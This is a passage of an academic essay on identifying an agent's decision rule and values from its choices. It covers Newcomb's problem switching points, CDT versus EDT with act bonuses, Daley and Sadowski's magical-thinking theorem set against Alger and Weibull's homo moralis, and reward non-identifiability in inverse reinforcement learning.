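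An observer cannot determine both w and b from a single switching point. If M is $10,000 and p is 0.6, then (2p − 1) × M is $2,000. An agent that switches at $2,500 may follow EDT with a bonus of $500 or CDT with a bonus of $2,500. If p rises to 0.9, (2p − 1) × M becomes $8,000, so the EDT agent switches at $8,500 while the CDT agent still switches at $2,500.

With both switching points, the observer can solve for the two unknowns:

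w = (switching point at 0.9 − switching point at 0.6) / 6,000

b = switching point at 0.6 − 2,000 × w

| Switching point at p = 0.6 | Switching point at p = 0.9 | w | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | $8,500 | 1 | $500 |
| $500 | $500 | 0 | $500 |
| $700 | $1,300 | 0.1 | $500 |

Two switching points always yield some w and b, so the observer needs a third to test the formula. Under the formula, the agent in the top row should switch at $5,500 when p is 0.75. A predictor that is right half the time is especially useful, because 2p − 1 is then zero and the switching point equals b under either rule.

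The agent in the bottom row follows neither rule completely. It might combine CDT and EDT, as Nozick proposed, or it might be unsure which is correct. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruistic agent who is unsure should hedge according to the stakes, and should therefore act on EDT even if it has much more confidence in CDT. If the agent is unsure, w is its credence in EDT, and its switching points would be the same as if it combined the two theories.

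The sums in the boxes affect how easily an observer can detect a bonus. The blog post *every one boxer has a price* considers an agent that one-boxes because its choice is evidence of what the opaque box contains. If that box may hold $1,000,000, the predictor must be at least 95% accurate to justify leaving $900,000 in the other box, and 99.95% accurate to justify leaving $999,000. Reducing the opaque sum to $1,001, as *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* did when questioning language models, similarly raises the required accuracy. A $500 bonus lowers the required accuracy by 2.5 percentage points when the opaque sum is $10,000 but by only 0.025 points when it is $1,000,000, so Newcomb's original sums are a poor choice for measuring a modest liking for one-boxing.

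### Measuring the switching points

The formula can give the wrong answer if utility is not proportional to money. Suppose a CDT agent's utility for money is the square root of the number of dollars, and it places a bonus of 10 units of utility on one-boxing. If the opaque box is empty, $100 in the clear box adds 10 units. If the opaque box holds $10,000, the clear box must hold $2,100 to add 10 units, because the square root rises from 100 to 110. The agent's switching point therefore depends on how confident it is that the opaque box is full.

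If the agent fully expects to take one box, that confidence equals p. The agent then switches at about $465 when p is 0.6 and about $1,430 when p is 0.9. An observer who assumed that utility was proportional to money would calculate that w is 0.16, even though the agent gives the evidence no weight when choosing.

Neal notes that adjusting the sums of money can allow for such utilities. Here, the clear box could hold a voucher worth $100 if the opaque box is empty and $2,100 if it is full. The voucher adds 10 units of utility either way, so the CDT agent's confidence no longer matters. The observer would first have to measure the agent's utility for money, but could do this with ordinary lotteries, because CDT and EDT agree about them.

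We know of no experiment that measures switching points in this way, but Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, came fairly close. In their paid experiments, one box held a guaranteed $1 and the other held $3 or nothing. They told some participants that an AI system had predicted their choice and others that a random device had determined what the second box held. They calculate that, for a purely evidential reasoner, the expected payoff of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing is 2pL − L − S, where L is $3 and S is $1. This is our formula with w = 1 and no bonus.

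By that formula, an EDT agent that wants only money should take one box if it thinks the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the second experiment, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. Yet between 42% and 45% took one box. Some of them presumably trusted the AI more than average, but it is hard to explain all these choices by the evidence alone.

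The results with the random device are also hard to explain under either rule. Against it, 26% of participants took one box in the first experiment and 15% did in the second. If these participants understood the task and valued money in proportion to its amount, they must have had a bonus of more than $1 for one-boxing, whether they followed CDT or EDT. Some may have made mistakes instead. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), who studied contributions to a group fund, note that random variation in people's choices should matter more when contributing costs little. The same applies to giving up $1, so the observer should check whether people still take one box when the clear box holds more than $1.

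Naito and Shirado fitted four models to the choices in the second experiment. The best one mixes causal and evidential reasoning with a weight q, which plays a similar role to w. None of the models includes an act bonus. Each person made only one choice, so Naito and Shirado could estimate q only for whole groups. They estimated it at 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random device, but the ranges were wide, and they do not consider the difference decisive.

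Facing the AI nearly tripled the rate of one-boxing. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so a constant bonus for one-boxing should be about equally common in both. If everyone followed CDT with such a bonus, the two groups would take one box about equally often. The difference is good evidence against that explanation for the participants as a whole, unless the value people place on one-boxing depends on whether someone has predicted the choice.

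Economists have more experience with this kind of measurement because they want to know why people give to charity. Some people want the charity to have more money, while others enjoy a "warm glow" from giving, which works like an act bonus. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997), in *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments*, varied each player's cost of contributing to a common fund from round to round, much as we vary T. They found that the warm glow differed between people and was small on average.

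Researchers often measure how much people reduce their own gifts when a charity receives more from elsewhere. A single such measurement fits many combinations of altruism and warm glow, which is the same difficulty an observer has with only one switching point. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) therefore repeated the measurement at different levels of funding.

A real bonus may also vary with the size of the sacrifice. Carpenter (2018), in *The Shape of Warm Glow*, ran a fundraiser that varied the incentive to give. Among participants who said warm glow was their main motive, he estimated that warm glow increased with the size of the gift, but at a decreasing rate. If one-boxing has a similar appeal, the bonus depends on T, and might be, for example, 20 times the square root of T.

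With this bonus, a CDT agent switches at $400 at either reliability, because 20 × √400 = 400. An EDT agent switches at about $3,117 when p is 0.6 and at $10,000 when p is 0.9. For the EDT agent, the formula for a constant bonus gives a w of about 1.15, which is too high. Even though the bonus varies with T, the observer can still distinguish the two agents by how their switching points respond to p.

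### When the bonus may change

The inference fails if the bonus can depend on p and M in any way. With b = (2p − 1) × M, a CDT agent has the same switching point as an EDT agent without a bonus in every version of the problem. Adding a fixed $500 to this bonus reproduces the table's switching points of $2,500 and $8,500. An EDT agent with a bonus of 500 − (2p − 1) × M switches at $500 in both problems. Because each problem adds its own unknown bonus, every value of w fits every set of switching points.

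However, the bonus need not be completely constant for the inference to work. Suppose it is the sum of one amount that depends only on the predictor's reliability and another that depends only on the prize. We can then use four switching points, shown here for an EDT agent with a bonus of $500:

| Opaque sum | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,500 | $8,500 | $6,000 |
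| $20,000 | $4,500 | $16,500 | $12,000 |

For a CDT agent, the increase would have to be the same in both rows, because only the part of the bonus that depends on reliability changes within a row. For an EDT agent, the increase doubles when M doubles. The general formula is

w = (increase at larger M − increase at smaller M) / [2 × (difference in p) × (difference in M)]

In the table, this is 6,000 / (2 × 0.3 × 10,000) = 1. A CDT agent may therefore value one-boxing more when the predictor is better, and more when the prize is larger, without appearing to follow EDT. To match the EDT agent, the extra value it places on one-boxing when the predictor is better must grow in proportion to the prize.

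Some ordinary motives might come close to this. For example, a CDT agent might feel grateful for the money in the opaque box and be willing to give up 20% of that gift to avoid seeming ungrateful. If it is certain it will take one box, its credence that the gift is there equals p, so its switching point is 0.2 × p × M. When M is $10,000, it switches at $1,200 if p is 0.6 and at $1,800 if p is 0.9. When M is $20,000, those points double to $2,400 and $3,600. The four-point formula would wrongly assign this agent a w of 0.1.

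The observer can detect this mistake by using a predictor that is right half the time. With that predictor, doubling M raises the grateful agent's switching point from $1,000 to $2,000, but doesn't change the switching point of an agent that has a constant bonus and really gives the evidence a weight of 0.1. Gratitude is also a poor explanation of choices that yield a w of 1, since the agent would have to feel that it owed twice what it had received.

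### When two acts are of the same type

To call a bonus constant, the observer must decide which acts count as the same type. An observer who concludes that the agent in the top row of the first table follows EDT is assuming that one-boxing with a 60% predictor and one-boxing with a 90% predictor are the same type of act. If "one-boxing against a reliable predictor" is a separate type, a CDT agent may place a constant value of $8,500 on it and a constant value of $2,500 on other one-boxing.

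It is reasonable to allow such a type because we often distinguish acts by their circumstances as well as by what someone physically does. Lying to a friend who trusts us is worse than telling the same lie to someone who expects it, and a person can care about this difference without calculating what the lie is evidence of. Similarly, a predictor that knows the agent well and fills the box accordingly may seem to have trusted the agent. The agent might then want to live up to that trust, but feel no obligation to a predictor whose guesses are little better than chance.

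Naito and Shirado's results give this some support. In unpaid scenarios about job interviews, mobile data and freelance work, people made the choice that corresponds to one-boxing 37% of the time when a human expert had predicted their behaviour, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when nobody had. Some participants said they wanted people, not AI, to make such decisions. At least some people apparently cared who was predicting them, though the human expert may also have seemed more accurate. However, participants who explained their choices in the paid task rarely mentioned a preference for one of the options.

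Insisting on the broadest possible type would also be arbitrary. "Taking one box" already leaves out many details, and an even broader type, "picking up a box", would include lifting boxes in a warehouse. Broome's principle does not settle which type to use, because people can disagree about whether a predictor's reliability makes it rational to prefer one type to the other.

The objection to the narrower type is that EDT agents respond to reliability and CDT agents ignore it. If an observer may sort acts by reliability after seeing the choices, any effect of the evidence can be explained as an effect of the act's type. For example, if the observer counts a predictor as reliable when it is right at least 75% of the time, a CDT agent should have the same switching point at 80% as at 90%. With $10,000 in the opaque box and a bonus of $500, an EDT agent switches at $6,500 for the 80% predictor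 and $8,500 for the 90% predictor. To explain those choices by CDT, the observer has to put the two predictors into different types. If every problem ends up with its own type, the requirement that the bonus be constant within a type no longer excludes anything.

We think "one-boxing against a reliable predictor" is a legitimate type if the observer defines it before seeing the switching points and the type covers several different problems. The observer can then test it by separating the predictor's reliability from the money. In this test, the 90% predictor seals its forecast in an envelope, and a coin flip decides whether the opaque box is filled. A CDT agent that values one-boxing against a reliable predictor at $8,500 still leaves up to $8,500 in the transparent box, while an EDT agent with a general bonus of $500 leaves at most $500, because its choice is no longer evidence about the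 money.

The CDT agent might reasonably care about the predictor only when the forecast decides what goes into the box, which would explain why the agent leaves less money behind when a coin decides. But a bonus for this narrower type should still be $8,500 when the opaque sum rises to $20,000, whereas the EDT agent's switching point rises to $16,500. To explain that change, the observer would have to add the size of the prize to the type. The type would then specify how reliable the forecast is, whether it determines the money, and how much money is at stake, which is everything EDT uses to calculate the value of the evidence.

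## A theorem that identifies evidential-looking cooperation, and a utility function that matches it

*Magical thinking* (Daley and Sadowski, 2017) studies people who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma as if their own choice affected the other player's. Its theorem shows that if a group's choices meet five conditions, an observer can calculate how strongly each person links the two choices. But the utility function in *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) produces the same choices in people who see no link.

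### A player who expects a match

Let C be the payoff to each player if both cooperate and D the payoff to each if both defect, with C larger than D. A player who defects gains x if the opponent cooperates and y if the opponent defects, and both gains are positive. The player's own payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | C | D − y |
| Defect | C + x | D |

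The player gives probability α to the opponent matching whatever the player does. With probability 1 − α the opponent decides independently, and an independent opponent defects with probability q. The two values are:

Value of cooperating = α × C + (1 − α) × [(1 − q) × C + q × (D − y)]

Value of defecting = α × D + (1 − α) × [(1 − q) × (C + x) + q × D]

Subtracting one from the other, the player cooperates when

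α × (C − D) > (1 − α) × [(1 − q) × x + q × y]

The earlier prison-term example fits this form, with C = −1, D = −5, x = 1 and y = 3. If α is 0.6 and q is 0.5, the partner makes the same choice as the player with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Silence is then worth −2.4 and confession −4, the same as the earlier EDT values.

People differ in α but share a belief about how it is distributed in the population. In each game, players with α above a cutoff cooperate and those below it defect. The belief q has to equal the share of players below the cutoff, so apart from the imagined link, everyone's expectations match how others behave.

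Daley and Sadowski regard the link as a cognitive error, since neither player can influence the other, but they note that EDT is observationally equivalent to magical thinking in these games. For an EDT agent, the probability that the opponent cooperates is higher by α if the agent cooperates than if it defects. The EDT agent may believe that the opponent reasons as it does, while the magical thinker imagines an influence, but both calculate the same expected payoffs. So even if utility depends only on payoffs, the choices fit both EDT with a belief in similarity and CDT with a false belief about what one's act can cause. An observer can't use the theorem to infer the decision rule without knowing which belief the player holds.

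### The five conditions

The observer knows which act each player prefers, or whether the player is indifferent, in every possible prisoner's dilemma played once against an anonymous opponent. The observer does not ask players for their beliefs or for a ranking of outcomes.

Four of the conditions, or axioms, concern one player at a time. Invariance requires that a player's choice stay the same if we add a fixed sum to every payoff or multiply every payoff by the same positive number. Continuity rules out a jump from strictly preferring one act to strictly preferring the other as x and y change gradually. Monotonicity requires that a player who is willing to defect in one game strictly prefer to defect when either gain from defecting increases and the other does not fall. Convexity requires that a player who strictly prefers to defect in two games also strictly prefer to defect in any game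 whose pair (x, y) is a weighted average of the pairs in those two games, and the same holds for cooperation.

The fifth axiom compares two players, one of whom stops cooperating at lower gains from defection than the other. When that player switches, most other people are still cooperating, so the gain that matters most is x. More people are defecting by the time the other player switches, so y matters more. The axiom therefore requires the player who is quicker to defect to be more sensitive to x relative to y.

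The theorem states that choices satisfy all five axioms exactly when the model can explain them, provided the distribution of α is not so steep that some games have more than one equilibrium. It also states that each player's α is unique, as is the share of the population that the player believes has a lower α.

To see how the choices determine these numbers, set C = 1 and D = 0, which invariance allows. Continuity, monotonicity and convexity together imply that the games in which a player is indifferent lie on a downward-sloping straight line, unless the player always cooperates or always defects. Two points determine the line. Suppose a player is indifferent when x and y are both 1.5, and again when x is 3 and y is 1. In the first game defecting gains 1.5 whatever the opponent does, so q drops out:

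α × 1 = (1 − α) × 1.5, which gives α = 0.6

In the second game,

0.6 = 0.4 × [(1 − q) × 3 + q × 1], which gives q = 0.75

The player therefore links the two choices with strength 0.6 and believes that three-quarters of the population have a weaker link. This calculation resembles that of w and b from two switching points, except that here the observer also infers a belief from the choices.

Daley and Sadowski cite experimental evidence on how well real choices meet the axioms. In some experiments, multiplying the payoffs had little effect on cooperation, and in several, cooperation fell as the gains from defecting rose. The evidence for convexity is only indirect, and nobody had tested the comparison between players because it was new.

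### Altruists, and people who dislike inequality

A theorem of this kind is useful only if its axioms exclude other explanations. In their *Supplement to "Magical Thinking"* (2016), Daley and Sadowski check whether the axioms exclude three popular ones: altruism, dislike of unequal payoffs, and reciprocity.

Altruists violate monotonicity. In one example, both players get $10 if they cooperate and nothing if they defect, while a lone cooperator loses $10. A lone defector gets $15 in one version and $30 in the other, so x rises from 5 to 20. An altruist values each dollar the opponent gets at 50 cents and is sure the opponent will defect. A magical thinker has α = 0.4 and is sure that an independent opponent will defect.

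| Lone defector gets | Altruist: cooperate | Altruist: defect | Magical thinker: cooperate | Magical thinker: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | −10 + 0.5 × 15 = −2.5 | 0 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2 | 0 |
| $30 | −10 + 0.5 × 30 = 5 | 0 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2 | 0 |

Raising the temptation to defect makes the altruist cooperate, because cooperating now gives the opponent $30 instead of $15. The magical thinker defects both times. Only the most altruistic people in a population switch to cooperating in this way in equilibrium, but one such person is enough to violate the axiom.

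The other two explanations fail in a different way. People who dislike inequality, especially when they are behind, will not cooperate with an opponent who is sure to defect, and neither will people who repay kindness with kindness. Both types cooperate only if they expect enough others to cooperate, so universal defection is an equilibrium in every game. Where some people do cooperate, a small increase in x can make cooperation collapse all at once. This breaks continuity, because the players who were most willing to cooperate go from strictly preferring cooperation to strictly preferring defection.

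The supplement does not claim to have covered every alternative. It says outright that other representations of the same choices may exist.

### The same values without the link

Alger and Weibull supply one. Their *homo moralis* is torn between getting a high payoff and doing what would be right if everyone did it, in the spirit of Kant's rule that one should act only on maxims one could will as universal law. The utility of an act is

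(1 − k) × actual payoff + k × payoff if the other player had done the same

The weight k, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. At 0 the person is purely selfish, and at 1 the person ignores what the opponent actually does.

Suppose such a person follows CDT and believes that the opponent defects with probability q whichever act the person chooses. If both cooperate, the actual payoff and the payoff from matching are both C. If the opponent defects, the actual payoff is D − y but the payoff from matching is still C. So the value of cooperating is

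(1 − q) × [(1 − k) × C + k × C] + q × [(1 − k) × (D − y) + k × C]

The term k × C appears in both brackets, and the weights 1 − q and q add up to 1, so we can take it outside:

k × C + (1 − k) × [(1 − q) × C + q × (D − y)]

Similarly, the value of defecting is

(1 − q) × [(1 − k) × (C + x) + k × D] + q × [(1 − k) × D + k × D]

which equals

k × D + (1 − k) × [(1 − q) × (C + x) + q × D]

When k = α, these equations are the same as the two for the magical thinker. The magical thinker expects the opponent to match the player's action with probability α, whereas the other player has no such expectation but gives weight k to what would happen if the opponent did match.

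In the prison example with k = 0.6, the moral person's utilities are:

| Player and partner | Utility from the sentence alone | Moral utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both silent | −1 | −1 |
| Player silent, partner confesses | −8 | 0.4 × (−8) + 0.6 × (−1) = −3.8 |
| Player confesses, partner silent | 0 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−5) = −3 |
| Both confess | −5 | −5 |

If the partner is equally likely to do either, silence is worth −2.4 and confession −4, exactly as before.

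The match covers whole populations as well as single choices. If we replace every magical thinker with a moral person whose k equals the thinker's α, the same people cooperate in each game. The share of defectors is therefore unchanged, and the belief q remains correct. A population of moral CDT agents thus satisfies all five axioms, and an observer could read the theorem as identifying each person's k. The theorem's numbers are unique only within a class of models that excludes this utility function. Daley and Sadowski exclude it by assuming that each player maximizes expected game payoffs, much as philosophers stipulate that the agent in Newcomb's problem wants only money.

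They do consider a simpler act-dependent utility, a direct gain from cooperating, and reject it. To reproduce their model, that gain would have to be

α / (1 − α) × (C − D)

which does not depend on x or y but grows in proportion to C − D. They find this dependence curious and see no intuition behind it. They also point out that it becomes stranger in other games, where the gain has to disappear or attach itself to the opposite act after a tiny change in payoffs. This is a good objection to a fixed liking for cooperation, which also breaks invariance, since a bonus of $5 matters less when all the payoffs double. It has much less force against *homo moralis*. C − D is how much better it is for both to cooperate than for both to defect, which is just what a person who asks "what if everyone did this?" would care about. If the two are equal, the question gives no reason to prefer either act,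 and if their order reverses, so does the recommendation.

Daley and Sadowski do not cite Alger and Weibull, but they discuss a related idea, John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, and accept that ethical motives may lead to similar behaviour in some settings. They prefer their own account because it allows people to differ and because it fits some further experiments. *Homo moralis* also allows people to differ, through k, so the argument depends mainly on those experiments.

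The match has one exception, which arises because Alger and Weibull apply their utility to strategies, which may be random. Suppose two players each get 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator 2. If k is 0.5 and the opponent cooperates two times in three, cooperating is worth 4.5 and defecting about 4.33, both to the moral person and to a magical thinker with α = 0.5. But the moral person does better, at about 4.56, by also cooperating two times in three, because the imagined opponent then randomizes as well. The magical thinker gains nothing from randomizing, because the imagined link is with the final act. An experimenter could therefore try to tell the two apart by offering a die and seeing who uses it. This would not isolate EDT, however, because an EDT agent who expects a similar opponent to adopt the same random strategy and roll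 a separate die would make the same choice as the moral person.

### Where the weight k might come from

Earlier, a taste that followed the strength of the evidence looked contrived. Alger and Weibull give a reason why one might exist. They ask which preferences would survive if people with higher payoffs became more common and nobody could see anyone else's preferences. Imagine a few newcomers who choose act A among residents who choose B. If newcomers meet each other with probability σ, their average payoff is

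(1 − σ) × payoff of A against B + σ × payoff of A against A

This is the *homo moralis* formula with σ in place of k. Alger and Weibull prove that, under some technical conditions, the degree of morality that resists newcomers is k = σ. For siblings, σ is one half. In their example of business partnerships, a new ethics course influences 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all partnerships are between classmates, which makes σ about 0.2.

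The same expression is an expectation when we calculate who prospers and a utility when we describe what the survivors want. Through selection, people can acquire a taste that matches the evidential calculation without making the calculation themselves, but that taste need not change with new evidence. If an opponent turns out to be a near-exact copy, an EDT agent raises α at once, whereas a person whose k reflects generations of ordinary encounters may not change it. An experimenter can therefore try to distinguish the two by varying how similar the opponent is, as some have done with language models. However, Alger and Weibull expect k to differ between kinds of interaction, and to be higher among members of one's own group when group membership is visible, so similarity might raise k as well as α.

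Published cooperation rates can be used to roughly estimate α or k. Daley and Sadowski report an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which each person played a single game. With C = 1 and D = 0, 60% cooperated when x and y were both 0.25, and 23% cooperated when x was 4 and y was 1. In the first game the cutoff is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so about 60% of people would have an α or k above 0.2. In the second, if people correctly expected 77% to defect, the average gain from defecting was 1.69 and the cutoff was 1.69/2.69, or about 0.63. These estimates assume that one of the two models is right, but we can't tell which from the data.

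The figures are also unstable. In a study with 75 rounds against changing opponents, cooperation settled at about 37% when x was 0.33 and y was 0.11, which implies that only about 37% of people are above a cutoff of about 0.16. Many such studies find that cooperation declines at first and then levels off above zero. Daley and Sadowski suggest that players may be learning that they have less influence than they thought. That would favour explaining cooperation by a belief rather than a value, since learning that opponents do not match one's choices is no reason to care less about doing what would be right for everyone. But the decline may also come from players learning how the game works.

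### Telling players the other's move

The two accounts make different predictions when a player already knows what the opponent has done. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had people play some prisoner's dilemmas without knowing the other player's choice and others after learning it. Daley and Sadowski report that 37% cooperated when they didn't know the choice, only about 15% did when they learned that the other player had cooperated, and almost nobody did when they learned of a defection.

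This pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which implies that someone who would defect after either piece of news should also defect without any news. If everyone obeyed the principle, the share of players who cooperate without news could not exceed the sum of the shares who cooperate after each piece of news, which is not much more than 15%. So, apart from random variation in people's choices, about a fifth of the players must have cooperated only because they had not been given any news.

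An EDT agent would do that, because its act gives it no evidence about a move it already knows, but a moral person with a fixed k would not. In the prison example with k = 0.6, silence is better than confession whether the partner is silent (−1 against −3) or confesses (−3.8 against −5), so the person stays silent with or without the news. A person with a lower k might defect after either kind of news, but would then also defect without any news. The experiment is therefore good evidence that *homo moralis*, applied to single acts, does not explain all of the cooperation.

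It is weaker evidence for EDT. Daley and Sadowski note that Clark and Sefton (2001) found some evidence that the pattern can reverse when people play the sequential game repeatedly, perhaps because repetition makes reciprocity more salient. They also cite an experiment by Morris, Sim and Girotto in which neither player learned the other's move, yet people cooperated more when they moved first than when they moved second. The order of moves doesn't change how similar the players are, so neither EDT nor *homo moralis* explains this result. A false belief in causal influence does explain it, because people may imagine that they can affect a choice the other player hasn't made yet.

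In several studies, people who defected were more likely to predict that their opponents would defect. We would expect this if players linked the two choices, but not if they differed only in k and all held the same correct belief about others. However, a moral CDT agent could also produce this pattern if it cooperated for moral reasons and only afterwards took its own choice as a sign of what similar people tend to do. To distinguish this agent from one that follows EDT, an experimenter would have to find out whether the expectation helped produce the choice.

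A defender of the moral account could also let k depend on what the player knows, since asking "what if we both did this?" may seem pointless once the other person has acted. If k = α before the player learns the other's choice and k = 0 afterward, the moral CDT agent matches the EDT agent in Shafir and Tversky's experiment too. The idea is not absurd as psychology, but it makes the player's knowledge part of the outcome, and the moral taste now disappears exactly when the player's choice stops being evidence about the other's.

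## Reward functions over states and actions in inverse reinforcement learning

Machine-learning researchers study the observer's problem for agents that make many choices in a row. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer its reward function, a numerical measure of what the agent is trying to achieve. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that in 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave two reasons for inferring reward functions. It could help model how people and animals learn, and it could supply a goal for an artificial agent that has to perform the same task.

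The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions. A state here is the agent's current situation, which its earlier actions may have brought about, so it is closer to what we have been calling an outcome. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state, given the current state and action. The agent receives a reward at every step and wants the largest total, but a reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much. The observer knows the transition probabilities and the agent's policy, which specifies what it does in each state, and tries to infer the reward function.

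A reward on states, R(s), depends only on the agent's state, so it resembles a utility function that values only outcomes. A reward on state-action pairs, R(s, a), can also place value on the act itself. A reward on transitions, R(s, a, s'), can depend on the next state s' as well.

Transition rewards, which also depend on the next state, contain detail that cannot be inferred from behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that raising the reward for one possible next state and lowering it for another doesn't affect the agent's choices if the average reward for each state and action stays the same. The act bonuses and the rescaled outcomes that made CDT imitate EDT differ in this way, because they gave each act the same average reward but distributed it differently across outcomes.

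### An agent as a planner plus a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed policy if the planner produces that policy from that reward function.

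Their no-free-lunch theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help identify the reward function, because the theorem applies even to an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation.

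This matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable total reward. Whatever a helper does, its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible under some reward function that the agent's behaviour cannot rule out.

One degenerate pair combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of 0 everywhere. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the observed action and 0 for every other action. We can also reverse both parts of this second pair, so that the observed action has a reward of −1 and the planner seeks the lowest reward.

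### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Scientists often deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and argue that this preference would not remove the degenerate pairs:

1. Given any compatible pair, a short instruction yields the policy: apply the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
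2. Given the policy, another short instruction yields each degenerate pair, such as "pay 1 for the action in the policy and 0 for any other, and take the action that pays most".
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
4. The pair that people would accept as an accurate account of the agent is probably a good deal more complex.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. One could invent a language in which the accurate pair has the shortest name, but that would assume the answer. By similar reasoning, reversing the sign of the reward function and adjusting the planner to match adds only a few symbols. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether an agent wants something or its opposite.

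Armstrong and Mindermann present the last step as a conjecture. They argue that an accurate account of a human has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. An accurate account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about the Allais gambles in 1974, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

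The main objection is that the shortest program for the policy might be the accurate planner applied to the accurate reward function. A reward for the observed action has to contain the policy, so the degenerate pair would then contain the accurate pair plus a few more instructions. Showing that the accurate pair is very complex does not answer this objection, because human behaviour is very complex too.

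A defender of the conjecture can reply that the accurate pair contains information that the policy lacks, namely how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. The greedy planner with a reward for the observed action never makes a mistake. Unless a short program can work out people's mistakes from their behaviour, the accurate pair must be longer, and nobody has found such a program. We think this leaves the conjecture plausible but unproved. The shortest program for human behaviour may already list a planner and a reward separately if brains contain them as separate parts. Otherwise, there may be no reason to expect the simplest description to divide behaviour as we would.

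One might also object that the argument would discredit simplicity in physics. We could replace the laws of nature with the single law "everything happens as it did", yet physicists still prefer better laws. The reply is that physicists want to predict events, including the results of experiments they have not yet done, while a complete policy already predicts everything the agent would do. We need the planner and the reward function for other purposes, such as deciding which of a person's choices to support and which to correct. The reply is most convincing about reversed signs, because two physical theories that differ only by a double negation make the same predictions, but a helper that reverses someone's reward function will work against them.

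Armstrong and Mindermann also consider changing the measure of simplicity. A measure that counts running time seems to penalise the reward for the observed action, because a greedy planner has to run the policy once for each available action. But a planner that can read the reward function's program could recognise its form and run the policy only once. If we instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, we can meet this requirement by using one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

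Speaking is also behaviour, so we need assumptions to learn from what people say about themselves. To treat the statement "if I were more rational, I would be exercising" as evidence that not exercising is a mistake, we have to assume that the speaker is sincere and knows what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want.

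How the agent reaches its decision is also evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could read her algorithm, we could see whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when she is likely to win or likely to lose. We would still have to establish that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability.

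### The decision rule as a planner

In Newcomb's problem, the planner is the decision rule and the reward function is the utility function. Our observer considers only CDT and EDT, which excludes planners that ignore rewards or seek the lowest one. But if rewards may depend on the action, the observer still can't tell which rule the agent follows. The crudest way to make one rule imitate the other is to assign a reward of 1 to the observed act, which an agent following either rule would then choose.

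Simplicity is more useful here than for human behaviour in general. Suppose an agent's switching points in many versions of Newcomb's problem are exactly those of an EDT agent that wants only money. To explain them by CDT, the observer has to add a bonus that contains the EDT calculation, so the explanation by EDT and a desire for money is shorter. A reward for the observed act would also have to contain that calculation, since the observer needs it to state the policy briefly. The main objection to Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture is therefore correct in this small case, which is easy because the agent makes no mistakes.

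However, the advantage amounts to a few instructions and does not grow as the observer sees more choices. If the observer has seen the agent one-box only once, the competing explanations are "EDT and a desire for money" and "CDT, a desire for money and a liking for one-boxing". Which explanation is shorter depends on how easily the language expresses conditional probability and causal influence. Simplicity counts against a bonus that copies the evidential calculation, but it gives little reason to reject an ordinary liking for one-boxing.

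### Two rooms and two levers

Most results in inverse reinforcement learning assume that the observer knows the planner. A common choice is a "soft" planner, which takes better actions more often instead of always taking the best one. If one action has a long-run value 1 unit higher than another, a standard soft planner takes the better action e (about 2.72) times as often as the other. The observer can then infer how strongly the agent prefers an action from how often the agent takes it.

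Suppose a mouse moves between a left and a right room. In either room, pressing the left lever puts it in the left room for the next step, and pressing the right lever puts it in the right room. The mouse presses the left lever 73% of the time in both rooms, and γ is 0.5.

The mouse may like the left room, which gives it a reward of 2 for each step it spends there. Both rooms offer the same options, so being in the left room is worth 2 more than being in the right room. The left lever secures this advantage one step later, when it is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. The odds of the mouse choosing the left lever are therefore 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%.

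The mouse may instead like pressing the left lever, which gives it a reward of 1, and not care where it is. The left lever is again worth 1 more than the right, so the mouse presses it 73% of the time, as before.

If we allow only rewards on states, we rule out the possibility that the mouse likes the lever. The observer can then conclude that a step in the left room is worth exactly 2 more than a step in the right room. Adding the same constant to both rooms' rewards would not change the mouse's behaviour, so the observer can learn only the difference between them.

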